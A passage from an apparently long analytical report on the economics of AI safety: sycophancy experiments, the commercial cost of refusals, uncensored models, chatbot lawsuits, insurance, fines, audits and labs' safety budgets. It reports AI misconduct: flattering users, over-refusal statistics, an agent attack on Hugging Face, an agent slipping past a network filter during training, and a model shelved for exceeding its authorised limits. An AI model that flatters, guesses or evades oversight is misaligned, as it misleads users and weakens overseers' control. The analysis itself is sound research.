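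After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 on a seven-point scale. The imagined quarrels had larger effects on people's judgement and similar or slightly larger effects on their opinion of the model.

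Flattery also raised participants' trust in the model by 6% to 9%, and many called the flattering version "objective" or "fair". A company can therefore gain users' trust by making its model less trustworthy. Part of the harm falls on people outside the conversation, who can't rate the model's answers. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

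The experiments probably overstate how much a developer would lose by making its model honest. They had no neutral version, so participants compared a model that defended them with one that condemned them, and few companies would sell the second. A tactful reply that explained the other person's view might have scored nearly as well as flattery, though Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

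One of the experiments also gave some participants a warm, informal reply and others a machine-like one. Warmth alone made no significant difference to how people judged the quarrel or whether they would return. If this holds for longer relationships with a chatbot, OpenAI could give GPT-5 a friendlier tone without making it agree with everyone, but that might not satisfy people who miss the agreement.

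### Whether the preference lasts

People who doubt that flattery pays usually reply that ratings on the day don't predict whether customers stay. Suppose that flattery makes each subscriber use a chatbot 2% more but drives away an extra 0.5% of subscribers every month. After n months, total use compared with an honest chatbot is

1.02 × 0.995ⁿ

which is above 1 for the first three months and just below it after four. These figures are invented too. A two-week A/B test would find nearly all of the gain and hardly any of the loss, so a developer that relied on such tests would choose the worse product.

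OpenAI's explanation is consistent with this. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The Decoder (2025) reported that weighting thumbs-up ratings heavily had led to dissatisfaction later. But OpenAI gave no retention figures, and the dissatisfaction must have appeared within a few days.

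The claim that users prefer honest models in the long run is plausible, especially where bad advice costs them money, but very little data supports it. The return of GPT-4o is evidence against it, because some of the people who wanted the model back could have been using it for more than a year. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the model again but did not observe whether they did. Developers could test the claim by following users of two versions of a model for a year.

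### What a refusal costs

There is much more evidence on refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) covers 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The categories include ethical refusals, based on safety, law or morality, and technical refusals, based on a stated lack of information or ability. Answers that express such reservations but still attempt the task are classed as disclaimers.

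| Answer | Share of all answers, % | Won, % | Lost, % | Tied, % | Won against an ordinary answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2 | 36 | 33 | 31 | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2 | 38 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7 | 30 | 39 | 31 | 25 |
| Technical refusal | 3.2 | 16 | 46 | 39 | 13 |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7 | 8 | 51 | 41 | 4 |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, though neither kind helped them. After adjusting for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the answers, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. He suggested that people accept a limit on what a machine can do more easily than a judgement on what they asked for.

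The penalty for each refusal is large, but refusals are rare. If the 37-point penalty applies generally, ethical refusals lower the overall win rate of the average model in this sample by only about one percentage point. That might still decide which of two close rivals ranks higher on the leaderboard, so a developer that advertises its ranking has some reason to make its model refuse less often.

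Many of the refusals that users dislike may not improve safety. An automated moderation tool from OpenAI did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, such as jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on those prompts, 11% on flagged prompts, and 15% on flagged requests involving illegal activity. Users were slightly more accepting of refusals when the request was plainly bad, but most still did not prefer them.

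Arena votes exaggerate the commercial cost in one respect. The voter sees the refusal beside another model's answer, while a person at home sees only the refusal and has to go elsewhere to find something better. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used ordinary chat logs to measure whether people stop talking to a model after it refuses. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this accidental variation to estimate

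τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

T is 1 if the model's first reply was a refusal. Y(1) is 1 if the user writes again after the refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is what the same user would have done after an answer. E is the average. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one user, so the method estimates Y(0) from users who sent very similar prompts and got an answer.

Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates on 13 pairings of a model and a user group. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does, so simple comparisons would have overstated the effect of refusals. For Koala-13b, adjusting for this reduced the estimated drop from 21 points to 3.

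The drop after a refusal also varied by user group. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points among general users but 2.9 in a sample selected for risky prompts. Continuing after a refusal does not mean a user was satisfied. Among GPT-3.5 users in the risky sample, 78% of non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. These users used the operator's computing power without getting what they wanted.

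These results are more reassuring for safety-minded developers than the votes Pasch analyzed, but they cover only the next message and don't show whether users cancelled subscriptions. The logs come from free research platforms, whose users include many enthusiasts and testers. The strictest models are also the hardest to measure this way. For example, Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few answered ones for comparison.

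*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more satisfied with hallucinations, or made-up answers, than with refusals. A developer that trained its model on satisfaction alone would therefore teach it to guess when it should admit that it can't answer. But refusals did not significantly lower people's satisfaction with the other answers they received, so the dissatisfaction seems limited to the refused request.

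### Refusing less, and refusing better

Developers can annoy fewer users without removing their safeguards. This reply is supported by better data than the one about retention. According to Anthropic's own figures, its newer classifiers refuse fewer harmless requests than its first ones and resist attacks better. The improvement came from better detection, so Anthropic did not have to permit anything new.

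How a model declines a request also affects how users see it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Some replies partially complied, giving general information but leaving out details that someone could act on. For example, if a person asks how burglars get past locks, the model might explain why some locks are weak without explaining how to open one. Partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Whether the users shown in the pairs had good or bad motives made almost no difference.

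Explaining a refusal also reduces users' dissatisfaction. In the experiment on hallucinations, giving a reason raised average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals, and those closer to the user's topic, won more votes. But people were still slightly less satisfied overall with explained refusals than with no refusals.

Kireyev's estimates for GPT-4 fit the idea that developers have improved. The penalty for a refusal fell from 17.4 points for the March 2023 version to 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. However, different people used each version, and the logs don't show whether OpenAI changed the wording of refusals, which requests the model refused, or something else.

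None of this helps with users who want exactly what the safeguard withholds. Better wording won't satisfy someone who wants working instructions for a weapon, and a developer should be content to lose that user.

### Models with few safeguards

Users who dislike refusals can choose open models modified to refuse less. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with the removal of safeguards. Only 3,471 held original uncensored models, and 8,164 were compressed copies for less powerful computers. The paper also identifies 1,643 applications on GitHub that used such a model, recommended one, or made one the default.

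These counts show that people supply uncensored models and take the trouble to repackage them, which suggests some demand. But we can't tell from the counts how many people use these models, since uploading one takes little effort and one popular repository could have more users than a thousand obscure ones.

OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. Its study *State of AI* (2026) reports that role-play made up more than half of the text that open models processed on the service in 2025, with programming second. This is weak evidence of demand for models without limits. Role-play includes ordinary adventure games and fan fiction, and its long conversations use so much text that a fairly small number of devoted users could account for much of it. Proprietary models had also handled about 70% of role-play earlier in the year, so their safeguards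 can't have put off most role-players.

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) tried to separate the effect of refusals from that of quality by using Arena votes to estimate how people choose between risky and safe prompts and between models. Proprietary models gave better answers and kept larger market shares despite refusing more, but their strictness let weaker open models compete for the risky prompts. The paper also estimated that the market could become more concentrated in favour of proprietary models if every developer had to apply the same moderation policy. A large developer with strict safeguards could therefore gain customers if a law imposed similar safeguards on its rivals.

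DeepSeek is the best-known case of a model that spread despite poor safety results. Its free chatbot topped Apple's American app chart in January 2025. Within days Cisco, which sells security products, reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had failed to block any of the 50 harmful prompts in its test. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

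DeepSeek's users seem more indifferent to safety than attracted to risk. Its app was free, and its models were cheap to run and open for anyone to download, which is enough to explain why developers tried them. Low prices also led Vercel's customers to move routine work to open models, though they still spent most of their money on Claude. There is therefore some evidence that price and openness contributed to DeepSeek's growth, but nobody has shown how much of it they account for.

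Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts on X in July 2025. Within a week, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's contract. The posts apparently did not deter the Pentagon, but officials had presumably chosen xAI before the scandal, so the contract is not evidence that the posts made the company more attractive.

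Most American users of AI assistants mainly use ChatGPT or Gemini. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 of them in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%, which leaves 17% for all others, including Grok, DeepSeek and Claude.

### What businesses buy instead

Flattery should appeal less to businesses, which have different reasons for choosing a model. A programmer whose chatbot praises faulty code often discovers the mistake within minutes, when the code fails. In Zou's survey, Claude accounted for a third of coding tasks but only 7% of overall use. Claude's skill at programming explains this difference at least as well as any dislike of flattery.

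Business customers don't necessarily want stricter models. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) tested Gemini and ChatGPT with sensitive statements and found that the public chat pages moderated answers more strictly than the APIs. This is likely because the developer is responsible for what appears on its own page, while a business using the API can add filters to suit its customers. A crime publisher, for example, would want very different filters from a children's tutoring service.

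Some data show that businesses and individuals get different levels of moderation, but none here show that businesses would pay extra for a less sycophantic model. The person who chooses the software may also be the one it flatters. A manager who asks an assistant to assess his own strategy could enjoy the answer as much as the participants in the experiments did, and his company would suffer from any resulting mistake.

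## Liability, insurance and the sale of safety testing

A manager who enjoys his AI assistant's flattery won't pay its developer to remove it. The people who suffer from his mistakes might want it removed, but they aren't the developer's customers. Courts, regulators and insurers can make the developer pay for some of the harm. Safety work then saves the developer money even when it adds nothing to sales, and other companies can run a business selling it.

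### The chatbot lawsuits

In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, partly over ChatGPT's agreeableness, which many users like. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports the states' claim that OpenAI designed the chatbot to win people's trust, and that it therefore reinforces delusions, encourages dangerous behaviour and helps people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

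Character.AI runs an app on which people create and talk to fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following a long and intimate exchange with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that Garcia's case and four others had ended in settlements with Character.AI, its founders and Google, which now employs the founders. The parties did not disclose the terms, so other developers cannot use the best-known outcome in this area to estimate what a similar failure would cost them.

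Character.AI announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after two lawsuits, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. In the autumn of 2025 it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The second change is stronger evidence that legal pressure works, because it meant giving up a use of the product that many teenagers wanted. But regulators and journalists were also pressing the company, and nobody can say how much the lawsuits contributed.

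OpenAI's best-known case concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents sued the company in August 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the harm at least partly on Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

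Plaintiffs keep filing new suits. The Hindustan Times round-up includes cases over a murder-suicide in Connecticut and a mass shooting at Florida State University, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced another three in October. These are still allegations, and the plaintiffs must persuade a court that a chatbot's answers caused a person's actions.

The court orders that plaintiffs seek can matter more than the money. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Mathias, who died in April 2026, want the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until its safety is independently verified. If they succeeded, passing a safety test would be worth as much to OpenAI as its whole business with children. The eight states went further, asking courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve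 themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. No other demand ties alignment research so directly to revenue, though a state court applying consumer law may well refuse it.

Ordinary damages have a weaker effect. The safety project in the earlier example would prevent far more harm than it cost, but it was profitable only if the developer had to bear more than 12% of that harm. If one victim in five sues, half of those win, and the winners recover everything they lost, the developer bears only 10% and still won't fund the project. Higher awards, easier proof, or lawyers who make suing cheaper could raise the developer's share above 12%.

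The threat of damages also encourages developers to avoid lawsuits in the cheapest way they can. Character.AI dealt with its problem largely by keeping minors out of open-ended chats, which protects them but doesn't make the chatbot better aligned for adults. Lawsuits can even discourage research, because a developer that tests for a hazard and finds it has created a document that plaintiffs can use to show it knew. Because the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its safety testing, a lawyer might just as readily advise a developer to make fewer promises about testing as to do more of it.

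### What a failed company can pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly on computing and staff, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. The lawsuits probably made it harder to raise money, but a company losing that much would have been in trouble without them.

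Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little a damages claim may be worth. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that in December 2026 a company backed by the venture fund Octave won the auction for the app and the business with a bid that included $24.7 million in cash, and that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a technology licence. Both sales still needed a judge's approval. The combined $44.7 million would have covered about five months of Character.AI's losses, and bereaved families have to share what is left with the company's other creditors.

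Much of the company's value had already gone elsewhere. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reports that Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal in 2024 and hired the founders as part of it. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that 66 of the 86 employees had moved to Disney by the time of the bankruptcy, and that Disney expected to pay them $180 million over three years. That is four times what both buyers together offered for what remained. Anyone who could foresee this outcome would have had less reason to spend money on preventing harm.

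Garcia sued Google and Character.AI's founders as well as the company itself, which brought in defendants who could pay. The bankruptcy judge declined to approve legal releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, and left the question of whether to allow them for later.

Liability has more force against a company with a great deal to lose. In August 2026 Meta settled claims from nearly every American state that its social networks had harmed children. Cobb (2026), in *Meta Settles Landmark Child Safety Case for Up to $17 Billion*, reported the settlement, and Fortune later put the figure at $18 billion. Even the lower figure is more than 8% of Meta's revenue for 2025. Meta also agreed to new safety measures and urged its competitors to adopt them. A company that has to pay for safety would like its rivals to have the same costs, so one large settlement can lead to safeguards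 at companies the court's order doesn't cover.

Anthropic could survive a bill of that size. thezvi counted $131 billion on hand in its prospectus, before the share sale. Anthropic also made the largest known payment by an AI developer so far, a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. Better alignment would not have prevented it, so AI companies' total legal bills overstate what safety research could save them.

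### Whether insurers reward safety

A lawsuit may come years after the decision that caused it, or never. An insurance premium comes every year, and an insurer that can recognise a safer system can charge less for it. A simple premium is

P = (1 + k)pL

where p is the yearly chance of a loss, L its size and k the insurer's margin for expenses and profit. Suppose a company is choosing between a careless AI agent with a 2% chance of causing a $5 million loss and a careful one with a 0.5% chance, and k is 0.4. These figures are invented.

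| What the insurer does | Yearly cost with the careless agent | Yearly cost with the careful agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices each agent separately | $140,000 | $35,000 | $105,000 |
| Charges both the average premium | $87,500 | $87,500 | $0 |
| Excludes AI losses | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |

The costs in the last row are the average losses the company would bear itself. Under an exclusion, the company still has most of its reason to choose the careful agent, provided it can tell which one that is. If the insurer charges everyone the same average premium, the company no longer has that reason. An exclusion does leave the company without protection against a bad year, and without an insurer that has its own money at stake and might inspect the agent.

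Until recently, most businesses' ordinary insurance policies didn't mention AI and so covered some AI losses by default, which insurers call silent cover. The premium didn't depend on which model a business used. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation arising out of generative AI.

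By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That is about 48 per state, and one insurer often files the same wording in many states, so the total overstates how many insurers are withdrawing coverage. A filing also only permits an insurer to use an exclusion and doesn't add it to any policy. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited so far and says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data breaches or professional services, that could also apply to AI claims.

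The amount of coverage an AI exclusion removes depends on its wording. An exclusion of claims "for" AI output is fairly narrow, but an exclusion of claims "arising out of" AI output might let an insurer refuse to pay for a forklift accident because a chatbot had drafted the warehouse's shift plan, whether or not the chatbot was safe.

A few insurers assess an AI system before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, wrote AIUC-1, an audit standard for AI agents, and arranges insurance for companies that meet it. Armilla, a Canadian company, assesses a customer's AI system before offering cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London. Its policy, launched in 2025, pays damages and legal costs if the system harms someone after performing worse than expected. Policies like these give a developer a direct return on safety, because a customer with a safer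 model should find cover easier to get. But a fall in a system's accuracy is easier to insure than a change in its aims, so premiums for the early products mostly reflect reliability, which customers already pay for.

Specialist policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, so an insurer could apply the black-box exclusion to nearly all of these models. The exclusion might also create demand for interpretability research, if that research ever produces explanations that an insurer accepts.

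Developers themselves struggle to buy enough cover. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, warns that the company may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". A cautious lawyer would include that warning anyway, but OpenAI's position suggests that the difficulty is real. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had found only about $300 million of cover for AI risks by the autumn of 2025. That is a sixtieth of Meta's settlement, and OpenAI was reportedly considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

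A developer that pays its own claims keeps the full benefit of preventing them, up to the limit of what it can pay, but no insurer checks its work. The market for AI insurance may improve with time. National Law Review compares it with insurance against hacking, where insurers first covered losses under policies that didn't mention hacking, then excluded them, and eventually sold separate policies. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many of those insurers began to require precautions such as multi-factor authentication, having learned from thousands of similar claims which precautions worked. Insurers have far fewer claims about misbehaving AI agents to learn from, and the models change every few months.

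### Fines and audits

The European Union's AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

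Anthropic is a convenient comparison because it has published its revenue. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, and about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. The table's 2026 figure assumes that fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's.

| Payment | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to earn it, at its third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
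| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| EU maximum, based on 2025 revenue | $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU maximum, based on 2026 revenue | about $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| Meta's child-safety settlement | $18 billion | 98 days |

The EU's maximum fine is based on the previous year's sales, so it lags behind the growth of a fast-growing company. For a fine imposed in 2026, the maximum would have been based on sales in 2025, when Anthropic was a fraction of its present size.

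Suppose that skipping some required tests lets a developer of Anthropic's size release a model two weeks early, that this raises its revenue by 10% for those two weeks, and that half the extra revenue is profit. On these invented assumptions, it would gain about $129 million. A 9% chance of the $1.5 billion fine would be enough to deter it, but the chance of the $138 million fine would have to be 93%. The Commission need not impose the maximum, so the real deterrent is probably weaker. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company that earns most of its revenue from recent models, losing European sales of the newest one could cost more than the fine.

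California's penalty alone is too small to deter a large developer, but it may still matter because a public finding that a company broke a safety law would help plaintiffs and worry business customers.

Illinois requires large frontier developers to have independent auditors examine their safety practices. Unlike a fine, an audit has to be paid for whether or not anything goes wrong. If every large developer selling in the state has the same duty, paying for audits puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage. The cost is also trivial for companies of this size. An audit costing $5 million a year would take about 0.01% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue.

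The duty creates a market for safety testing that doesn't depend on what customers want. It could also strengthen the other channels, since an insurer could ask for the auditor's report and a court could ask why the developer ignored it. How much the duty improves safety depends on what the auditor has to check. If the auditor only confirms that a developer followed its own written plan, a developer with an undemanding plan will pass easily.

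### The market for safety testing

Some companies sell safety work directly, which is the clearest evidence that somebody will pay for it. The best official count, from a survey the British government published in 2024, found 524 firms in the UK supplying AI assurance, meaning services that measure or check whether an AI system is trustworthy. Together they generated about £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms. Only 84 specialised in AI assurance. The others included consultancies and technology companies that offered it alongside many other services.

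That makes the industry small compared with the one it checks. Anthropic brought in a similar sum about every week in the third quarter of 2026, although revenue is a broader measure than value added. The survey's definition also covers much more than alignment, including checks for bias and compliance with data protection law. Nobody has published an official figure for the part of the market that tests whether models pursue aims of their own.

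Forecasts are far larger. The British government thought the British market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. Juniper Ventures, which invests in AI safety start-ups, put the potential world market in 2030 at $276 billion. Because an investor in such companies gains if others believe a figure like that, it should count as advertising until sales begin to approach it.

Funding rounds are better evidence because investors put up money, though those investors are betting on future customers. Irregular, which tests how well models can hack and has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's partners include the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic, which hope to extract biological discoveries from models trained on scientific data.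 Such customers can make interpretability profitable even if they don't care whether chatbots are deceptive, and the tools might later help people who do care.

Security companies have made most of the notable acquisitions. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI for $180 million. The acquired companies' products mainly protect the customer itself, by stopping attackers from manipulating its AI systems or extracting data.

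AI developers also buy safety testing, and sometimes they buy the company that provides it. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses. The deal showed that safety testing has market value, and it also gave a developer control of a tool that businesses use to check developers' models.

### Who the tester works for

Whether a tester gains by finding problems depends on why the client wants the test. A bank about to let an agent move money wants to hear about every fault, because it will bear the loss if the tester misses one. Some developers also pay testers for finding faults. Anthropic has offered outsiders up to $25,000 for a single jailbreak that works across many kinds of forbidden request, and testers earn nothing unless they succeed.

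A developer that needs a certificate to satisfy a regulator or a customer wants to pass. In a hypothetical case, an auditor earns $2 million a year from such a developer, and reporting a serious fault would reduce the chance of keeping the contract from 90% to 60%. Reporting it would therefore cost the auditor $0.6 million on average. If hiding the fault would cost $5 million in lost business and lawsuits if discovered, the auditor does better financially by keeping quiet unless the chance of discovery is above 12%. A tester with few possible clients has to consider this trade-off. Developers can also influence what a tester publishes without paying for it, as when METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

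The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to check their pollution. They reported in 2013 that auditors hired by the factories often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

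The incentives in AI auditing are similar enough for the result to matter, although chimney smoke is easier to measure than a model's aims and two auditors may disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe. A state could charge developers a fee, choose the auditors itself and have another team repeat some of the tests. An insurer that chose the auditor and paid the claims could do much the same job, because it would lose money whenever a lenient audit led it to insure a bad risk.

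## What companies spend on safety and how investors price it

Courts, regulators and insurers can make a developer do some safety work, but its managers decide how much more to do. The budget they set and the launches they delay or cancel are some evidence of what they think the work is worth. Investors make their own judgement when they price the company.

### Safety's share of the computing

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers regularly publish how they divide their computing power, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own. About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. For research driven by AI, safety's share was about 12%.

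Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic called these estimates conservative and said computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on people's expertise. A researcher who spends months working out what a model's internal numbers mean may cost a lot in salary but use little computing power. The week may also not have been typical, because Anthropic chose it and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents in the middle of it.

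The share also depends on what a company counts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that developers publish how they divide their computing about every two weeks and have auditors check it. In their made-up example, 64% of a company's computing goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse and 21% to serving customers, with 7% idle. If all the other research is safety work, safety gets 6% of research computing and 4% of all computing. Counting the classifiers as safety raises its share of all computing to 8%.

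Dean and Larsen would count research as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. Under this rule, RLHF would add nothing to the safety share. A company that counted everything its safety teams did could report a much larger share for the same research.

Anthropic has not said what the 6% cost, but it can be roughly estimated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. If half of the 2026 spending went to research and July's 6% share was typical, safety research used at least $220 million of computing in six months, or 1.3% of revenue. Salaries would add to this.

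A company's safety budget reflects what managers expect to gain from additional spending more than how valuable they think safety work is overall. A company might earn $500 million from its first $100 million of safety work and nothing from the next $100 million. It would then stop at $100 million, so a small share of spending doesn't mean that managers think safety is worth little. Even their expectations about additional spending are hard to infer from Anthropic's budget, because its legal form lets it fund safety work at a loss.

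Some safety spending protects the developer's own operations. Mint reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 during the month. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. A company running that many agents on its own systems would have reason to pay for such monitoring even without customers.

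In July 2023, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to superalignment, research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the promised share. Leike, who had just resigned, also said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

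The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had in 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If a company starts with one unit of computing and triples it every year, it has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 unit-years over four years. A fifth of the original unit, used for all four years, is 0.8 unit-years, or 2% of the total. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still ended up with a smaller share than Anthropic reported in 2026.

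Developers have also been late on commitments that cost little to meet. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but it didn't publish the revision until August. Writing such a document costs almost nothing compared with training a model, so money can't explain the delay.

### The pledge to pause

In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

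When Anthropic made the promise, it had little revenue to lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year there is a 10% chance that safeguards for a new model are three months late, and that the company loses 30% of its revenue while it waits. The expected cost is about $140 million a year based on Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and about $510 million based on the third quarter's. The same promise costs more as the company grows, so the managers who made it come under more pressure to drop it.

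The safety argument for the change is that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would take the lead. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it said "you can't do safety from second place", a remark the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included in a list of complaints about the company. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list. The argument has some force in a race, but it would excuse almost any decision to continue, because a rival is nearly always close behind.

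Anthropic has since acted consistently with its new policy. Wang and Soni (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company released a new Opus model ten days after Dario Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to pace itself. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

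Amodei answered Calvin by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic something, including delaying Mythos, aggressively filtering questions about biology, clashing with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agreed that the costs were substantial but thought other considerations had forced several of the decisions.

The refusal to sell to Chinese companies is the only one of these with a published cost. In a February 2026 statement about the Pentagon dispute, Amodei said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Even $300 million would have been 6.5% of its 2025 revenue. The estimate of lost revenue is Amodei's own, and the decision had more to do with national security than with alignment, but it does show that the company will sometimes turn away customers on principle.

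### Paused, shelved and restricted models

OpenAI stopped more work in 2026 than its rivals are known to have. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

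Safety is a good explanation for shelving the model, but so is product quality, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority. Legal risk may also have mattered. A Senate inquiry was already under way, and a new incident involving a model that had failed its developer's own tests would have been very hard to defend in court. Marketing is the least convincing explanation, since a flagship model that breaks its limits is bad publicity and OpenAI did little to promote the decision.

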